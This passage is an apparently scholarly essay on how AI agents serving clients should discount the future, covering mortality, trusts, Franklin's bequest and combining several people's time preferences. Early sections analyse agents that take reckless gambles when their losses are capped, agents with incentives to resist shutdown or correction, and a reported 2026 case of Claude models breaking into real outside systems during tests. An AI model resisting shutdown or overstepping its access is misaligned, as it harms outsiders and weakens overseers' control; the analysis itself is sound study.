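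Their example is an assistant whose user will end the conversation if satisfaction drops to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. Suppose the user has 10 points of satisfaction left and this is the final round.

| Action | Possible change in satisfaction | Average change | Average change if the agent can lose only 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
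| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the agent picks the extreme one because 90 of the 100 points it might lose don't count against it. With a long conversation ahead, the agent would lose much more by ending it, so it asks for detail and builds up the user's satisfaction before taking risks. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' calculations, the agent stops choosing the risky answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. An agent with plenty of the resource in reserve picks the action with the best average outcome, whatever its horizon.

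Rewarding a safer action can help here, if one exists that cannot lead to the same disaster. Raising the penalty for a disaster would not help, because the agent's loss is already capped. The model is simple, with a single resource and perfectly rational agents, but many real situations resemble it. For example, an agent with a short contract and a nearly empty trading account has much to gain from a desperate bet and little to lose, while its client may be left with the debts.

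A patient agent has a lot to lose from being shut down, so it may resist shutdown, as safety researchers worry, but it also avoids actions that would get it shut down. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the agent can expect to resist successfully. When its chances are poor, as they are for most agents today, a longer horizon may well make it behave better.

Agents can also overreach without any distant goal. In 2026 Anthropic analysed several incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had given too little weight to evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

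A wish to complete the task at hand is enough to explain what the models did, though this doesn't show that they had no long-term goals. A shorter horizon would not have stopped them, since the harm and the reward both lay within a single test. Better containment or a stronger aversion to harming outsiders might have. The incidents also suggest that we should take little reassurance from the right answers models give when asked about an obviously harmful plan, because in practice a model may have to notice for itself that a plan is harmful while carrying it out.

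### Planning for a client without wanting to keep running

In the safety argument, looking far ahead and wanting to survive are parts of the same trait. They are easier to separate in an agent that works for someone else, because it can act on a client's patience without being patient itself. A pension agent has to plan for a client's life at 85, but it need not care whether it will still be running then.

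The separation is not automatic, because an agent that cares only about the client's old age may still have a reason to survive to provide for it. The strength of that reason depends on what would happen without the agent. In Saklakov's model, shutdown ends all reward. Suppose instead that the reward is the client's benefit, whoever provides it, and that a replacement would serve her 95% as well. With a 1% yearly risk of shutdown, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would then give up at most 1.5 years' reward to remove the risk, down from 48.7. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would not remove the risk even if it had to give up nothing beyond the year spent on it, because the client would lose more from that year than from the risk. A neutral agent with a thirty-year mandate would not remove it either.

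Good replacements therefore do more to remove the incentive than a large change in the discount rate does, and the client keeps the benefit of a patient agent. Developers can help by making it easy to hand over records and plans, and by rewarding agents for the client's results instead of for how long they stay in service. This also benefits the client, who will probably want to change providers at some point in thirty years.

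This works only if the agent expects its successor to pursue the same ends. If it has misunderstood what the client wants, it will judge a corrected replacement to be worse than itself, perhaps much worse. People most need to switch the agent off in this situation, and the more weight it gives to the client's life at 85, the more it will think she stands to lose from the replacement.

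## Whose death should count: mortality, uncertainty and what happens when the person dies

The weight an agent should give to its client's life at 85 depends partly on how likely she is to reach that age. A 45-year-old woman has about a 51% chance at 2023 American death rates, according to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. So even an agent that ignores her impatience should give a benefit at 85 only about half the weight of the same benefit now, provided nobody else can enjoy it.

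The economist Menahem Yaari developed the theory behind this in 1965. Let S(t) be the chance that a person will be alive in t years, and ρ her pure time preference. A benefit of size u that arrives in t years, and that only she can enjoy, is worth

u · S(t) · e^(−ρt).

Each year of delay reduces this value by a share ρ because she is impatient and a share h(t) because she might die, where h(t) is the hazard rate at that age. Her full discount rate is therefore ρ + h(t). *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) illustrates the second term with a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may come and eat them first. If the crows have a 10% chance of arriving on any day, the bird should discount ripe berries by 10% a day, however patient it is.

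The same calculation for people with no impatience at all (ρ = 0) gives these figures.

| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of living ten more years | To give up 1,000 units now, they should want more than this in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 30 | 0.09% | 98.8% | 1,012 |
| Man of 30 | 0.21% | 97.5% | 1,026 |
| Woman of 60 | 0.69% | 90.4% | 1,106 |
| Man of 60 | 1.13% | 85.1% | 1,176 |
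| Woman of 85 | 7.18% | 25.5% | 3,922 |
| Man of 85 | 9.27% | 17.8% | 5,610 |

These averages are calculated as if death rates at each age will stay at their 2023 levels. If medicine improves, people will live longer than the averages. An agent that knows its client smokes or has just received a diagnosis can estimate that client's lifespan more accurately.

The earlier twenty-year example used a 2% yearly chance of death, which is far too high for a woman of 45. About 91% of women that age reach 65. At that survival rate, an agent that counts only mortality would give up 1,000 units now for anything above about 1,104 at 65. A neutral agent would accept anything above 1,000, while the woman herself, if she is also impatient at 3% a year, would want more than 2,011. Impatience therefore accounts for almost all of the disagreement in middle age. At 85, mortality matters much more than an impatience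 of 3% a year.

Designers also shouldn't give an agent one mortality rate for its client's whole life. At a constant 2% a year, the agent would require 1,221 units in ten years to give up 1,000 now. That is too impatient for a client of 30 and too patient for a woman of 85, who has only a one in four chance of living to receive the benefits.

Yaari also showed that mortality need not affect decisions about money. Suppose a large group of 85-year-old women each put $1,000 into a fund that earns 2% and divide it after a year among those still alive. Each survivor gets about $1,099, a return of almost 10%. Mortality raises the return a patient woman needs to keep saving, but it raises the fund's return by the same amount, so it gives her no reason to spend faster. Real annuities work on this principle but pay less, because insurers have costs and people who expect to live long are keener to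 buy them. They also usually leave nothing to heirs. Still, an agent should find out what an annuity would pay before it runs down an old client's savings because she may not live to use them.

### What mortality leaves unexplained

People discount the future far more than their chance of dying would justify. Tannira and Bettencourt cite earlier research in which mortality alone predicts discount rates roughly 10 to 100 times lower than those people and animals show. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults' mean discount rate was about 33% a year. That is roughly 30 to 50 times the yearly death rate of Americans aged 60, and well over 100 times the rate at 30. Even the rate of 5% or so that economists typically use in models of the whole economy is about seven times the death rate of a 60-year-old woman.

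Mortality better explains some decisions late in life. Tannira and Bettencourt model retirement with death as the only reason to discount the future. People in the model retire when the growth rate of their earnings falls below their death rate, which happens between ages 62 and 67, much as it does for Americans. But the model needs a death rate at 65 of about 0.7%, while the life table gives 1.0% for women and 1.6% for men.

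Not everything that mortality leaves unexplained is impatience, and poverty is a striking example. In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's models, a person gets well-being only from spending above what they need to subsist. The growth term of the Ramsey rule, ηg, then becomes

ηg · c/(c − s),

where c is what the person spends and s is what they need for necessities. Take someone who spends $25,000 a year, needs $20,000 of it, and expects spending to grow by 2% a year. With η = 1.5 and no impatience at all, this person should require a return of 15% before saving another dollar. Someone with the same needs who spends $50,000 should require 5%.

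An agent that saw the poorer client turn down a 10% return might record that she is very impatient. It would then keep spending her money too fast after she got a better job. An agent that "corrected" her impatience would do worse, because it would make her save money she needs for rent. An agent should accept her choice and record her poverty as the reason for it.

Dread is another part of human time preference that an agent should keep. Many people would rather get a painful thing over with, which looks like negative discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt treat the waiting as a separate harm. Suppose a woman of 60 with no impatience must have an unpleasant operation whose benefits don't depend on when she has it. Each year of delay gives her about a 0.7% chance of dying first and so avoiding it. If a year of dread is worse than 0.7% of the operation itself, she should have it at once. An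 agent that discounted the pain but ignored the dread would keep postponing the operation.

### Uncertain hazards and poor forecasts

Ignorance can also look like impatience. In 1998 Peter Sozou considered someone who faces a constant hazard rate but doesn't know what it is. Suppose they think that low rates are more likely than high ones, and give each possible rate λ a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has an average of k. Their chance of still being able to collect a reward after t years is the average over all these possible rates:

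∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists use to describe how people discount future rewards. With an uncertain hazard rate that averages 10% a year, a reward due in ten years keeps 50% of its value, compared with 37% if the person knew that the rate was 10%. A reward due in fifty years keeps 17% instead of less than 1%. The curve flattens because a high hazard usually destroys the reward early, so a reward that survives for decades probably faced a low one.

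*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus and colleagues, 2019) applies this to artificial agents. Reinforcement learning normally uses exponential discounting, which amounts to assuming the agent knows the hazard rate exactly. An agent that is unsure how risky a client's investment is should use a flatter discount curve, even if it is not impatient.

But the agent should also update its estimate of the hazard over time, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows how. With the beliefs above, the expected hazard falls from k to k/(1 + kt) after t years without a loss, so someone who began by expecting 10% a year should expect 5% after ten safe years.

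This learning can prevent the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting usually brings. The person in the earlier example planned on Monday to wait for 30 on Wednesday, but took 16 when Tuesday came. If their weights, 1/(1 + t), reflect an uncertain hazard instead of impatience, and both offers are still open on Tuesday, the person has learned that the hazard is probably lower than they feared. The 30 now has a two-thirds chance of lasting until Wednesday, so it is worth 20, which is more than 16, and the person keeps waiting.

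Dasgupta and Maskin object to Sozou's model as an explanation of why people abandon their plans. The model implies that someone who plans in February to do their taxes on April 1 should be more determined by the end of March, since nothing has removed the task. But people tend to put it off.

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation depends on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, which offers a bigger meal but will probably ripen later. Either may ripen early. At first the bird does best to watch the blackberries, partly because the bigger meal might come soon. As days pass and nothing ripens, the chance of an early meal falls, and the bird loses more from this at the blackberry bush because the meal there is bigger. Eventually it does best to switch to the raspberries. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution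 gave animals and people an urge to switch that is right in typical situations but leads to mistakes in others.

If they are right, an agent should calculate when a switch makes sense rather than copy the human urge to switch. The same goes for Sozou's curve, which suits hazards that are steady but unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It fits human mortality poorly because a woman's yearly chance of dying rises from 0.7% at 60 to 4.1% at 80, and this rise generally outweighs any evidence from her survival so far that her risk is low.

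Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson went further in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). The people in their model are perfectly patient and face no hazards, but they have trouble imagining the future. When they picture how good a later event will be, the picture is right on average but contains random errors, and these grow with distance. A sensible person doesn't take such a picture at face value. They move their estimate towards what events of that kind are usually worth:

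estimate = usual value + D(t) · (picture − usual value).

If the variance of the errors grows in proportion to the delay, D(t) is again the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + αt), where α is the variance added per year divided by the variance of events' true values. If the usual value is zero and α is 0.1, people who care about every date equally will still, on average, treat a benefit of 100 as worth 50 if it is ten years away and 33 if it is twenty years away.

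In this model, better forecasters discount the future less. An agent whose errors grew a tenth as fast (α = 0.01) would value the same two benefits at about 91 and 83. If it copied its client's discount rate, she would lose much of the advantage of its better forecasts. If it applied her apparent discounting on top of its own discount for forecast error, it would value the benefit twenty years away at only 28.

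The agent can't fix the problem just by using a lower discount rate for everything. Suppose the client thinks that later life is usually worth 60 a year, but hers will be worth only 20 because of an illness she doesn't know about. Ten years ahead, with α = 0.1, she will on average expect 40, so she gives that year too much weight and needs a better forecast of it. The agent must also allow for its own errors. If it takes its forecast for year 30 at face value, it will be more patient than is justified.

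Poor foresight can't explain all impatience. The people in Gabaix and Laibson's model change their minds as events get closer, but they never want to restrict their own future choices, because they have no problem of self-control. The savings experiments found that some real people do want to. An agent can get some idea of which problem its client has by showing her a clear forecast of her income at 80 and asking again how much she wants to save. If she now wants to save more, some of her impatience came from poor foresight, and helping her with it isn't paternalistic. If she understands the forecast and still wants to spend, that is probably what she prefers.

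### The client's hazard or the agent's

So far the hazard has been the client's death, but an agent also faces hazards of its own. Its provider may go bankrupt or replace it with a newer model. Tannira and Bettencourt note that people who work on reinforcement learning often read the discount factor γ as the chance that the interaction will continue for another step. That makes sense for an agent that earns reward only while it runs, but an agent that acts for somebody else should not discount for its own hazards.

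Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being retired each year, so it has about a 12% chance of still running in twenty years. It is deciding whether to put money into an index fund for the woman of 45. If it discounts for both its own survival and hers, it will invest 1,000 units now only if the fund would be worth more than about 9,100 when she is 65. But the fund will still be hers after the agent is retired, so the agent should discount only for her chance of living to 65, which gives a threshold of 1,104.

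In general, the weight on a benefit t years away, before any impatience, should be

B(t) · [A(t) + (1 − A(t)) · q].

B(t) is the chance that the beneficiary will be alive at time t, A(t) is the chance that the agent will still be running, and q is the share of the benefit that would arrive without the agent. For the index fund, q is 1, so the agent's survival doesn't affect the threshold. If a replacement would do the job 95% as well, the threshold rises only from 1,104 to about 1,154. If q is zero, as it might be for a trading strategy that only this agent understands, the threshold is about 9,100. In that case, the client should probably have a simpler strategy, or the agent should write down how this one works.

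The opposite mistake is to plan as if the client will live as long as the agent runs. An agent that expects to run indefinitely might persuade a woman of 85 to give up 1,000 units now for 1,100 at 95. Because she may die before then, the expected value of that payment to her is about 280 units.

The beneficiary may be someone other than the client, or more than one person. If a couple are both 60, the wife has a 71% chance of reaching 80 and the husband 60%. If their deaths are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will reach 80, so an agent should discount a pension that pays while either spouse is alive much less than a trip for one of them. The value of a future gift to a hospital depends on whether the hospital will still exist.

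Growiec and Prettner extend this to all of humanity. They separate m, the yearly chance that an individual dies, from M, the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct, and leave out every other reason to discount. A selfish person discounts for both, since either would end their own consumption. If births balance deaths, the head of a dynasty who cares equally about every member discounts only for M, because someone else will consume what a dead member would have. In the long run, a planner for all of humanity uses the same rate as the dynasty head. With m at 1% and M at 0.1%, the selfish person's rate is 1.1%, while the dynasty head's rate and the planner's long-run rate are both 0.1%.

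Growiec and Prettner also calculate a discount rate based on the survival of a person's genes. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births only partly offset deaths, and with these numbers the rate is about 0.6%. They offer this as a possible evolutionary source of impatience. But that doesn't give an agent a reason to discount at that rate, since the agent works for the client, not for her genes.

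Their paradox is that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction will discount the future more, and so become less willing to pay for long-term projects, including those that would prevent extinction. They allow an important exception where people are convinced that a project will lower the risk. If the risk is 1% a year, humanity can expect about another 100 years, and a project that permanently halves the risk would add another 100. An agent would count that gain if it forecast the risk and knew that the project changed it, but not if it used a discount rate with a fixed 1% for extinction.

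### When the principal dies

An agent that uses the right hazard rate may still outlive its client. Under common law, an agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court applied this rule to a borrower, Rousmanier, who had given his lender, Hunt, a power of attorney to sell his share in a ship. Rousmanier died still owing the money, and the court held that his death had ended Hunt's power, which would have survived only if Hunt had held an interest in the ship itself. A modern durable power of attorney continues if the principal loses the capacity to decide, but it too ends at death.

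An AI agent may not learn right away that its client has died. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) says that a principal's death ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. A human broker would usually hear within days, but a program that pays bills and rebalances a portfolio might go on for months without being told. Courts need not treat such a program as a legal agent, but the rule is still a good guide to building one. The program should check now and then that its client is alive. If she has died, it should stop making choices on her behalf and hand its records to her executor.

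A client who wants her wishes carried out after she dies needs an arrangement that her death doesn't end, such as a trust. She transfers property to a trustee, who legally owns it but must manage it for the beneficiaries. The trustee owes duties to these people, who may want the money at different times, so it can't simply keep applying her time preferences.

The usual case is a widow who receives the income from a trust for life and children who get the capital when she dies. If a $1 million trust held bonds paying 5%, the widow would get $50,000 a year, but with inflation at 3% the capital would be worth only about $554,000 in today's money after twenty years. Shares that pay dividends of 2% and grow by 5% a year would pay her $20,000 in the first year and leave the children about $1.47 million after twenty years, also in today's money. The trustee has a duty of impartiality and may not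 favour either side without good reason. American law commonly lets trustees invest for the best total return and then adjust how much of it counts as income.

An impartial trustee can still give beneficiaries unequal shares. If the will puts the widow's comfort first, the trustee should too. But the trustee should not act on their own patience, or on that of whichever beneficiary calls most often. Where the will sets no priority, impartiality comes close to using the neutral rate, adjusted for each person's chance of being alive.

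The law also limits how long the dead can control property. The traditional rule against perpetuities voids a gift in trust if its ownership might still be unsettled more than 21 years after the death of the last relevant person alive when the trust began. In practice, this stopped most family trusts after about a century. England now allows 125 years, and some American states let family trusts last forever. An ageless trustee would suit a perpetual trust well, which is one reason to think harder about whether to abolish the limits.

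Charitable trusts may generally last forever, but courts watch those that pile up money without spending it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1914) said it would sooner redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose than let it accumulate indefinitely. In *Frazier v. Merchants National Bank* (1936), the same court was more relaxed about a long accumulation for Salem Hospital. It thought it safer to suppose that the hospital, or something like it, would still be there to use the money, which was in effect an estimate of the hospital's hazard rate.

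### Benjamin Franklin's 200-year plan

The best-known test of such patience began when Benjamin Franklin died in April 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at interest to young married craftsmen. After a hundred years, each city could spend most of its fund on public works, and after another hundred, the rest would go to the city and its state.

Franklin assumed a steady 5% return, which turns £1,000 into about £131,000 in a century. Each city would spend £100,000 of that. According to his codicil, which ExplorePAHistory reproduces, the remaining £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century "if no unfortunate accident has prevented the operation". That is about $18 million at the 1790 exchange rate.

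Boston's fund reached only about $4.5 million by 1990 (Woltman, 1990, *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*). Philadelphia's reached about $2 million, of which the city's own share was about $520,000. Billy Penn (2023), a Philadelphia news site, attributes the gap between the cities to different management. Boston's shortfall is equivalent to losing about 0.7% a year for two centuries, and Philadelphia's to losing about 1.1%. These are only two funds, but they give some idea of the hazards a very patient agent should expect even when nothing dramatic happens. Those hazards would matter more to its plans than a few tenths of a percent of impatience.

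The money did do some good. In 1893 Boston's managers set aside $322,490, a little under three quarters of what Franklin had planned for the first round of public works, and that sum later paid for a technical school. Philadelphia's money helped create a science museum, and The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* records a second gift of $850,000 after the 200 years ended.

But Franklin's money outlasted its purpose. Nealon (1993) reported in the *Boston Globe* that the Boston fund was by then lending to medical students instead of apprentices. People also fought over the fund, and Rounds (2012), in *Reliving the 200-year Saga of Benjamin Franklin’s Massachusetts Trust*, counts the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie among the participants in the earlier disputes. In 1958, when the fund held about $1.58 million, the state legislature tried to end part of the trust early for the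 benefit of the school. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court stopped it in *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960). Over the next three decades the fund almost tripled while American prices rose about four and a half times, so waiting left Boston with less in real terms.

An agent that followed the codicil literally would have kept looking for married apprentices. A better agent would have noticed that the purpose was failing, but with Franklin dead, it would have needed someone else with the authority to change its instructions. Franklin had at least set an end date, "not presuming to carry my views farther". In 1993 the court held that the trust had expired in 1991 and that the money, by then nearly $5 million, belonged to the city and the state. The legislature then passed a law that gave the money to the school, which had been counting on it for 34 years.

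## One agent serving several people with different rates

Franklin's trustees served borrowers, cities and later generations who would have wanted the money at different times. An agent that works for a couple, a family or a firm has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Even spouses can expect to live for different numbers of years. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has about 50% more years left to live than he does, partly because women tend to marry older men.

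Suppose a husband discounts at 10% a year and his wife at 1%, and their agent chooses between benefits they will enjoy together, such as improvements to their house. The obvious way to reflect both their time preferences is to average the weights they give to benefits at each date. If the average weight at t years is A, the yearly rate it implies is −ln(A)/t.

| Delay | Husband's weight | Wife's weight | Average | Implied yearly rate |
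|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.947 | 5.4% |
| 10 years | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.636 | 4.5% |
| 50 years | 0.007 | 0.607 | 0.307 | 2.4% |

The couple's rate falls because the husband gives distant dates almost no weight, so nearly all of the average comes from his wife. This falling rate leads the agent to break its plans. Suppose the couple can have 1,000 units of well-being in twenty years or 1,400 in thirty. Today the agent values these at 477 and 553, so it plans to wait for the 1,400. If it averages the spouses' weights again twenty years later, the 1,000 is available at once and the 1,400, still ten years away, is worth only 891. The agent then takes the 1,000, even though neither spouse's preferences have changed.

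Larger groups behave the same way. Jackson and Yariv show that if people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average weight on a benefit t periods away is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve. An agent that uses this average can therefore reverse its preferences as time passes, even if none of the people it serves would.

### Why a compromise rate fails

The agent could avoid reversals by discounting at one fixed rate, say 5.5%, halfway between the spouses' rates. But it would then sometimes refuse what both of them want. Suppose a change of plan would give them 200 more units now, 1,000 fewer in twenty years and 1,000 more in forty. The husband values the change at +83, because he cares mostly about the 200. His wife values it at +52, because to her the later gain makes up for most of the loss. At 5.5%, the agent values it at −22 and turns it down.

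Suppose the members of a group discount exponentially at different rates. Jackson and Yariv prove that if their agent also discounts exponentially and agrees with every preference they all share, it must use one member's discount factor. If no two members have the same factor, the agent must copy that member's preferences entirely and ignore everyone else's.

Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, similarly showed that a group ranking that respects unanimity, ignores the past and is consistent over time can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. A ranking is stationary if it stays the same when every option is pushed back by the same amount of time.

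Voting doesn't help much either. Jackson and Yariv show that majorities can prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, so the person with the middle discount rate doesn't always decide the vote. In a version of their example, three business partners choose how much the firm will pay out in each of three years.

| Payouts | Partner who counts only this year | Partner who halves the value with each year of delay | Partner who does not discount |
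|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Plan B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Plan C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Two partners prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. If the firm's agent holds a vote between two plans and then another between the winner and the third plan, the plan that enters last always wins. An agent that schedules the votes therefore chooses the outcome, even if it has no discount rate of its own.

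People who choose for groups have the same problem. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked people to choose payments for groups whose members had been assigned different discount factors. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Groups that decide for themselves may also be present-biased. An International Growth Centre policy brief (IGC, 2024) reports a field experiment in which 425 female community health workers in Pakistan divided up work over three weeks. Randomly formed groups were more present-biased than individuals.

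### The Procrastinator's Peril

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, works out what this means for designing AI agents. His main example, the Procrastinator's Peril, combines two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 a day, while a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9 a day. The agent adds up the discounted value of both.

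| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But tomorrow the agent will face the same four options with the same values, so it will put off work for another day. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four.

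Pitis shows that this does not depend on the particular numbers. He starts with requirements that most people would accept. The preferences of each person, and of the agent that serves them, must be orderly enough for expected values to represent them. What each of them wants today for tomorrow must match what they will want tomorrow. If everyone is indifferent between two plans, the agent must be too. The method for combining people's preferences must work for any combination of them, and everyone's preferences must be able to affect the result. Pitis proves that no agent can satisfy all these requirements if its preferences about the future depend only on its present situation and not on what happened before.

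The core of the proof is short. By a 1955 theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, orderly preferences and shared indifference imply that the agent's value for a plan is a weighted sum of the people's values, with a fixed weight w for each person. Now move the plan one step into the future. The part of the sum that belongs to person i shrinks by that person's discount factor, so it becomes wᵢγᵢ times their value. But the agent also has a discount factor of its own, γ, and by that reckoning the part becomes wᵢγ times their value. The two can agree for everyone only if

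γᵢ = γ for every person i,

so the method works only for people who all discount at the same rate.

Pitis shows that the agent will be consistent if, after each period, it multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor. In the Procrastinator's Peril, both objectives start with a weight of 1. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. This method requires the agent to remember only one extra number for each person or objective.

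The drawback is that the impatient side quickly loses its influence. After ten days, play has a weight of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and work has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so play has less than 0.3% of the total. The couple's rates are closer together, so the change is slower. The husband's share of the weight falls from 50% to 29% after ten years and to 1% after fifty.

### Is it fair for the impatient to lose influence?

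Millner and Heal (2018) had found the same rule for changing the weights five years earlier, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, a reply to Jackson and Yariv. They argued that the impossibility depends on the extra assumption that a group must judge its future by the same rule whenever it looks ahead. If the group gives this up, it can take everyone's impatience into account and still keep to its plans. They also pointed out that the planners in the laboratory made only one-off choices, so the experiment did not test whether they would later stick to a plan.

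Millner and Heal defend the shifting weights with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner gives them half each. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner then applied equal weights again to what was left, it would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share. Lowering her weight over time in effect takes into account what she has received.

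There is also some evidence that households work like this. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study in which Abi Adams and colleagues rejected the idea that a household's spending follows one fixed discount rate. They found a much better fit with a model in which each member keeps their own rate and the weights shift over time.

But the rule lowers people's weights as time passes, whether or not they have received anything. Suppose the husband and wife hire an agent today and have no important joint decision to make for twenty years. By then his weight will have fallen to 14% of the total, even though he has had no early share to make up for it and cares about that day's decision as much as she does. The result also depends on when the clock starts, and the day a couple happened to install an agent is not a natural starting point in the way the day of the inheritance is for the twins.

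Pitis also worries that a perfectly consistent agent will keep carrying out the preferences people had at the start, however much those preferences have changed since. Franklin's codicil had this defect. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes some fresh weights into the shifted ones, so the original preferences gradually fade.

Pitis tests this by supposing that, over the first ten days, the procrastinator goes from wanting to play every day to wanting to play only occasionally. The "share kept" is how much of the old weights the agent carries over at each step.

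| Share kept | What the agent does | Value to the person on day one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 50% | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 90% | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 98% | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 100% | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

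If the agent keeps 98%, the person on day one loses almost nothing, because they hardly care what happens after day 50. Everyone who comes later gets the occasional play they have come to want. The agent is no longer perfectly consistent, but this does very little harm. This looks like a sensible default for any agent that will work for the same people for decades, although Pitis leaves open how to choose the share.

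### If everyone had the same time preference

Pitis also mentions a simpler way to avoid the impossibility. Harsanyi's theorem already assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, which can be justified on the grounds that some probabilities are better supported than others. If there were likewise an "objective" time preference that everyone ought to have, the agent could use it for all of them. Pitis does not argue that there is one, and notes that the agent would have to replace people's actual preferences with ideal ones.

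Supporters of temporal neutrality believe that having no impatience at all is such a preference. An agent that took their view would avoid the problem with our couple. Differences in lifespan would not bring the problem back, as long as the agent forecast survival separately instead of counting it as part of each person's impatience. A plan made today can give the spouses equal weight if both are alive at 80, and the agent will still prefer that plan when the time comes.

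An agent that corrects impatience can therefore serve several people more easily than an agent that copies it. This is an advantage in a household, but it isn't evidence that the husband is wrong to be impatient. It would be odd to override his preferences just because they are hard to combine with his wife's.

### Dividing the money

When people can enjoy a benefit separately, the agent may not need a group rate. It can divide the money and manage each share at its owner's rate, as the planner did for Ada and Bertha. This also prevents the drift of money from grandmother to grandson that Eden found when one planner runs a whole family's budget.

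*Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) studies the group's combined spending in such cases. Suppose two branches of a family own equal halves of a $1 million trust that earns 5% a year and should last forever. One branch discounts at 10% and the other at 1%. If η is 1, each branch does best by its own standards by spending a percentage of its half each year equal to its discount rate. The last column gives the discount rate of an imaginary single owner who would spend the whole trust at the same pace as the two branches combined. That rate is the average of the branches' rates, weighted by how much each is spending.

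| Year | Impatient branch spends | Patient branch spends | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 9.2% |
| 10 | $30,300 | $7,500 | 8.2% |
| 50 | $4,100 | $36,900 | 1.9% |

The combined rate starts close to the impatient branch's rate and ends close to the patient branch's. Heal and Millner prove that whenever a group manages a shared resource efficiently, the group's rate approaches the lowest rate of any member. This happens without anyone becoming more patient, because the impatient members take their share early and the patient members own most of what remains.

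After ten years, the impatient branch would probably want to divide the trust equally again. An agent that started afresh with equal weights would agree, so the plan is not time-consistent in the strict sense. But Heal and Millner point out that if any change needs everyone's consent, the plan is safe from renegotiation because the patient branch would refuse. An agent can get the same protection by recording at the start who owns what.

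*Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, by Millner and Heal, compares dividing resources efficiently among a group's members with having them vote on how the whole group should consume. If the members can commit to a plan, division always leaves everyone better off than voting. This gives an agent whose clients have different rates a good reason to propose separate accounts before calling a vote. But a couple can't divide a decision about where to live, and a town can't divide a flood barrier, so some decisions will still need a group rate.

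### Generations who have not been born

Future generations can't hire an agent or refuse to renegotiate a plan. In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) asked what discount rate a planner should use if it also takes their preferences into account. In their model, each person lives for one period but also cares about later periods, discounting them at a rate that children inherit from their parents. The planner must discount exponentially, give some weight to every person in every generation, and prefer one plan to another whenever all of them do.

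Jackson and Yariv's planner must follow any preference shared by everyone alive, which forces it to adopt a single person's preferences. Feng and Ke's planner must follow a shared preference only when future generations hold it too, so it can give weight to everyone's preferences. But if people's tastes differ and the time horizon is long enough, this planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual.

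The reason shows up after a single period. Let λᵢ be the weight the planner gives to person i today, and sᵢ the weight it gives to that person's child. The planner cares about what this family enjoys next period for two reasons: the parent cares about it, and so does the child. If the planner's discount factor is δ and the parent's is δᵢ, then

δλᵢ = δᵢλᵢ + sᵢ.

Since sᵢ has to be above zero, δ has to be above δᵢ. The same is true of every family, including the most patient.

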